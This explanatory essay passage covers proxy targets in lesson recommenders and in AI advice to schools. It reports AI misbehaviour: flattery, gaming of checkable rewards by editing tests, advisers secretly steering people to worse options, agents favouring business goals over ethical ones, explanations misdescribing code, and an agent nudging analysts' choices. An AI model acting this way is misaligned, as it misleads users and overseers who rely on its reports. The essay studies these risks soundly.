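Some lesson recommenders learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries different sequences of exercises, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. It may need a huge number of attempts, and the early ones are often bad. Liu, Liu and Long (2025), in *Personalized Education with Ranking Alignment Recommendation*, explain that collecting results from real students would take too long and that poor early recommendations could harm their learning. Researchers therefore mostly use simulated learners.

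Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, trained a language model to plan sequences of 5, 10 or 20 exercises. Its main reward is the learner's gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

reward = (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

When a simulated learner's score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, the program receives a reward of 30/60, or 0.5. It receives the same reward, 5/10, when a learner goes from 90 to 95. A five-mark gain near the top therefore counts as much as a thirty-mark gain in the middle, so the average reward could look good even if weaker learners gained little.

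The program also receives rewards for keeping to the requested length, varying its sequences and choosing exercises of suitable difficulty. Difficulty is the share of all students who get an exercise wrong. The difficulty reward is 1 for an exercise at the ideal level, 0.61 for one that is 0.1 away and 0.14 for one that is 0.2 away. The ideal level comes from earlier sequences whose main reward, the measure of learning, was above 0.9, so the difficulty reward is not an independent check on that measure.

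During training, the model proposes eight sequences for each learner. The method compares them on all four rewards without adding the rewards together, then adjusts the model to favour sequences that the others don't beat. This avoids choosing fixed weights, but someone still had to choose the four rewards, and none of them measures whether a pupil enjoys maths or remembers it next term.

The starting and final scores come from a simulator, a neural network trained on real students' past answers to predict whether their next answer will be right. Wang, Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.77 for their method, using sequences of 20 exercises on data from the learning site Junyi. They report 0.57 for the next best method, a figure they took from that method's paper.

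One of the weaker results shows why these scores should be read with caution. A simple recommender that always chose the topic the learner had about a 50% chance of having mastered scored −0.26. At that rate, a learner who started on 50 out of 100 would finish on 37. Twenty exercises would rarely make a real pupil lose that much knowledge, even if the pupil got tired or confused. The simulator probably lowers its predictions after a run of wrong answers, even if a real pupil would have learned from the mistakes.

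Results can also depend heavily on the simulator. Liu, Liu and Long tested a standard method called DQN on two simulated learners built from the same students' records. After 200 questions, it scored 0.645 on one and 0.005 on the other. Some simulators may allow less improvement than others, but the ranking of methods also changed, so a developer's choice of method could depend on the simulator. After 30 questions on a simulator with hand-written rules, a method called CSEAL scored 0.476 and DQN scored 0.113. On a simulator trained on Junyi's records, CSEAL scored 0.019 and DQN scored 0.293.

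A gain in simulation is a proxy for a gain on a real test, which is a proxy for lasting knowledge. Training makes the gap between simulated and real gains more important, because selecting recommenders for high simulated scores also favours those that benefit from the simulator's errors. Testing on new students' records doesn't solve this if the same simulator still estimates how much they learned.

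Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a trained recommender on real pupils in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had the same chatbot and course materials, but half got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the order for the rest (Needleman, 2026, *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*). Any difference in results must therefore come from the order of problems or from chance. The Hechinger Report treats the personalised order as a success but points out that the pupils were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and that personalised ordering may not work as well for pupils who are behind.

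### When engagement and learning rise together

Engagement still matters to schools despite the prayer-app result, because a pupil who never opens a program can't learn from it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils who worked alone never used it, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. The schools had expected two half-hour sessions a week, according to LA School Report.

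The researchers gave some of these pupils a human tutor to keep them engaged with the software. Engagement rose by 71 to 80 percent, but this added only one to four minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not improve, perhaps because the added time was too short to affect learning.

Larger increases in supervised practice have coincided with better results. In Tennessee, the larger test gain came in the programme's second year, when pupils who were still taking part practised for about 45 minutes a week. In India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools that already had Khan Academy. They tested whether more structured support in school would improve the amount and quality of pupils' practice, and found large gains in learning (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*).

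In Sierra Leone and Tennessee, adults set aside time for the software, and teachers or the test-based exercises determined what pupils worked on. Neither programme chose lessons to bring pupils back. The prayer app's recommender chose lessons based on what learners with similar histories had done, and its users had more sessions but lower mastery. Minutes of use are probably a fair proxy for learning when a timetable sets them and the exercises suit the pupil. They are less reliable when the software can increase them by changing what it offers.

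## Experiments with language models that advise on what to measure

In the systems described so far, people chose the target that the software optimised. A head teacher who asks a chatbot which pupils to support, or how to judge a new programme, may leave the choice of target to the chatbot as well.

Suppose the head has tried two reading programmes. The first raised test scores by an average of 4 points and cost $200 per pupil. The second raised them by 3 points and cost $100 per pupil. If the head asks which one worked better, the chatbot would pick the first if it compared average gains and the second if it compared gains per dollar. If it makes only one of these comparisons, the head may not notice that there was a choice of measure.

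### What developers train a language model to do

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The network gives every possible next word a probability. Training reduces the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 1.6 at p = 0.2 and about 0.2 at p = 0.8. If most published advice judges reading programmes by test scores, a model trained this way will tend to suggest test scores too.

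Developers then use ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that reproduces their choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The raters can be people or other language models.

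Developers also train models by rewarding them on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that passes tests. A program can check that the code for a dropout model runs, but not whether dropout was the right thing to predict.

None of these targets is the outcome the school wants. An answer can read like expert advice, get high ratings and include working code, yet still recommend a poor way to choose pupils.

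### Pushing the reward too far

A reward model is a proxy for what raters want, so it is subject to the Goodhart effect. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave an early demonstration of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the large model rose and then fell.

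One of their methods generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The stand-in's score, measured from where it started, followed the formula

score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's. For this method, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

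| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Stand-in's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

In this experiment, choosing from 100 answers worked better than choosing from 10,000, but a developer who saw only the smaller model's score would have kept adding answers. The problem was less severe with larger reward models. The stand-in for people was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't show at what point real people would have become dissatisfied.

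### Approval and flattery

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it to users because the model's answers had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

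A model can also flatter a user more when it has information about them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed with users more when they had this context, and a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increases in three of the five models. One model showed no significant change. A chatbot with a record of a head's enthusiasm for a reading programme might therefore judge the programme too kindly.

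Users' ratings don't reliably reveal bad advice either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with help from an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, which raised the odds of people preferring it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. The lower ratings give some information about quality, but a developer who relied on them would see most of the harmful advice marked as helpful.

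A language model that flatters users in conversation may not skew its calculations towards their beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two AI coding agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by writing and running code, analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt included an anti-immigration belief, both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Human research teams' estimates had shifted in line with their beliefs. The study covered one question with one dataset, but it suggests that a head who mentions what she hopes to find won't necessarily get different numbers.

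### When agents pursue a checkable goal

Rewards for checkable tasks can also be gamed. For example, an agent that can edit the tests for its own code can earn the reward without solving the problem.

Agents can also do well on a measured goal at the expense of another, and teams of agents may be more prone to this than single agents. Anthropic researchers compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible while limiting misinformation. The teams consistently did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one, so a manager who tracked only the business goal would have preferred them.

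### Asking a model to build a risk score

A district could ask a language model to write its early warning system. The code would have to account for decision dependence, because past help affected the outcomes in the records. In the earlier example of foster pupils, a model trained on every record would understate the risk for pupils without a mentor.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models handle this problem. They used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, testing six in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in September. Each request described a problem, explained the columns in a dataset, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. They sent each request to each model 30 times, for 9,240 responses in all. They assessed the code and its accompanying explanation but did not run the code.

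| Setting | Past decision | What the code should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Whether to investigate a call about a child | Risk of another referral within six months if no one investigates |
| Healthcare | Whether to enrol a patient in a care programme | Cost of care without the programme |
| Employment | Whether to enrol a jobseeker in training | Earnings without the training |

Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions. The code could learn only from people who had not received the intervention. It could learn from everyone, with the past decision as an input, and then set that input to "no" when making predictions. Or it could learn only from people who had not received the intervention, but give more weight to the kinds of people who usually received it. For example, if only one in five pupils of some kind had no mentor, each pupil of that kind without a mentor would count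 five times.

The seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance. One gave no hint about the problem. Three described the problem in plain language, with increasing detail about the target, how decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions. One gave the target and the necessary assumption in formal notation, another specified which records to train on, and the last gave the target, the assumption and the procedure.

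This table gives the percentage of responses with suitable code for five of the seven prompts. The first figure in each cell is for the six older models and the second is for the five newer ones.

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| Plain description of the setting | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| Formal target and assumption | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
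| Which records to train on | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

Without a hint, none of the older models wrote code that dealt with decision dependence in child welfare or healthcare. Among the newer models, most of the successes in child welfare came from Claude Opus 5.5, which produced suitable code in 24 of 30 attempts. Fable 5.1 did so in 7 of 30, and the other three models in 3 of 90 combined.

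The much higher rate in employment may not carry over to schools. The employment records come from a job-training study that is well known among researchers who study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from published work on it. Similar published work is unlikely to exist for a school district's records.

The models' answers to the prompt without a hint can be defended, because the researchers asked for a prediction of new referrals without stating the target they had in mind. Code trained on all the records does predict new referrals under the decisions that staff made in the past. But a head who has never heard of decision dependence would probably ask in much the same way. The newer models needed only a plain description of the setting, but a head who knows to include one has already spotted most of the problem.

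### Warnings that don't change the code

The explanation often mentioned a problem that the code did not solve. This happened in 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, 40 percent of their healthcare responses and 14 percent of their employment responses. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the explanation also made clear that the code did not estimate what would happen without an investigation. A careful reader could have acted on that warning, but an administrator who copied only the code would still get the wrong risk score.

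Some explanations were misleading. When the older models received a plain-language description, 8.1 percent of their responses claimed to estimate the intended outcome when the code didn't, or described the code inaccurately. Without a hint, the rate was 3.8 percent. The description may have helped the models word their explanations correctly more reliably than it helped them write the right code. The newer models rarely made such claims with either kind of prompt.

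Suitable code can still give wrong answers. The accepted methods need records of everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and schools often lack these records. When the prompt specified which records to use, only 21 percent of the newer models' suitable responses named an assumption that the method needed, compared with 2 percent of the older models'. In the healthcare setting, even suitable code would predict cost, the flawed label from the earlier hospital audit.

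Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in the study, to score the responses. For the newer models, its judgement of the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 checks, so scoring errors probably explain little of the result. They recommend stating the target and the training records in the prompt, then checking the code rather than relying on the explanation.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

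Checking a model's code won't help if the reviewer has already accepted the model's choice of what to measure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the technical work while an expert decides what to measure. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

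In Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. They decided whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, which comparison method to use, which farms to include and how to weight them.

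A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report that the figure was 92 percent for the choice of outcome measure. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time. In the trial, disagreement raised the chance of switching by an estimated 53 percentage points.

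The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). However, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the reading-programme example, where the choice of measure determined which programme came out ahead.

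Most of the analysts did not acknowledge the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People also failed to acknowledge such influence before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed manipulated asking prices as closely as students' valuations did. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it.

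### How much to make of the deference

Following the agent was not in itself a mistake, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view might reasonably accept a good argument for either. KIberblick reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no view at that point, since they were experienced in the method but new to farming. The agent also had instructions to favour one side, which a commercial chatbot may not have.

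Removing those instructions wouldn't make the advice neutral. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many districts asked the same model how to judge a programme, they might all adopt the same measure, and their agreement could look like independent support for it.

The agent probably also improved the technical work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Still, a school could plausibly get a better-executed analysis of a measure that nobody there had really chosen.

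Expertise may help more on tasks where an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while taking a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts checked the agent's work more often but finished less. In the trial with the farming cooperative, experience didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. The analysts in that trial had no error to catch, because the agent was, in the researchers' words, "making the case for only one option".

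### Admissions officers who were not swayed

A much larger field experiment suggests the opposite. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. They trained two models on past admissions decisions, one on a single year of records and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73 percent of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

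For each application, admissions officers saw the score from a randomly chosen model. Lee and colleagues could therefore compare outcomes when officers saw the higher or the lower of two reasonable scores, without deliberately giving anyone a worse model. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33.

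The estimated effect is not distinguishable from zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval, from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, includes effects that would matter to applicants. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that range would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. The test was also mild for many applicants, because almost half of the differing pairs were only one step apart. Larger gaps didn't produce a consistent pattern.

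Even so, the result contrasts sharply with that for the analysts, among whom the agent's preference raised an option's share by 72 points. This is probably partly because the admissions score was only a number, while the agent supplied arguments that people could adopt as their own. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and an established way of reading them, and no one used the score as a cut-off. The score roughly reflected what the university had done with similar applicants before, which experienced officers may already have known.

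The two experiments also involved different kinds of decision. An agent's argument can easily change which of two equally defensible measures someone chooses, but most applicants to a very selective university will be rejected whichever of two similar scores an officer sees. The results are more alike for final decisions, because the effect on the analysts' recommendations was also uncertain.

None of these tests took place in a school office. A counsellor with a list of risk scores is somewhat like the admissions officers, because the counsellor knows the pupils and the score is one piece of information among many. A head who asks a chatbot how to judge a reading programme is closer to the analysts, but usually has less statistical training. If those comparisons hold, the advice would influence the choice of measure more than decisions about individual pupils, and a review of how often counsellors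 override the list would not show that influence.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. KIberblick recommends that users write down their own leaning before they start. Before asking a chatbot whether the reading programme had worked, the head would then decide whether the programme was meant to raise scores, save money or get children to read at home.
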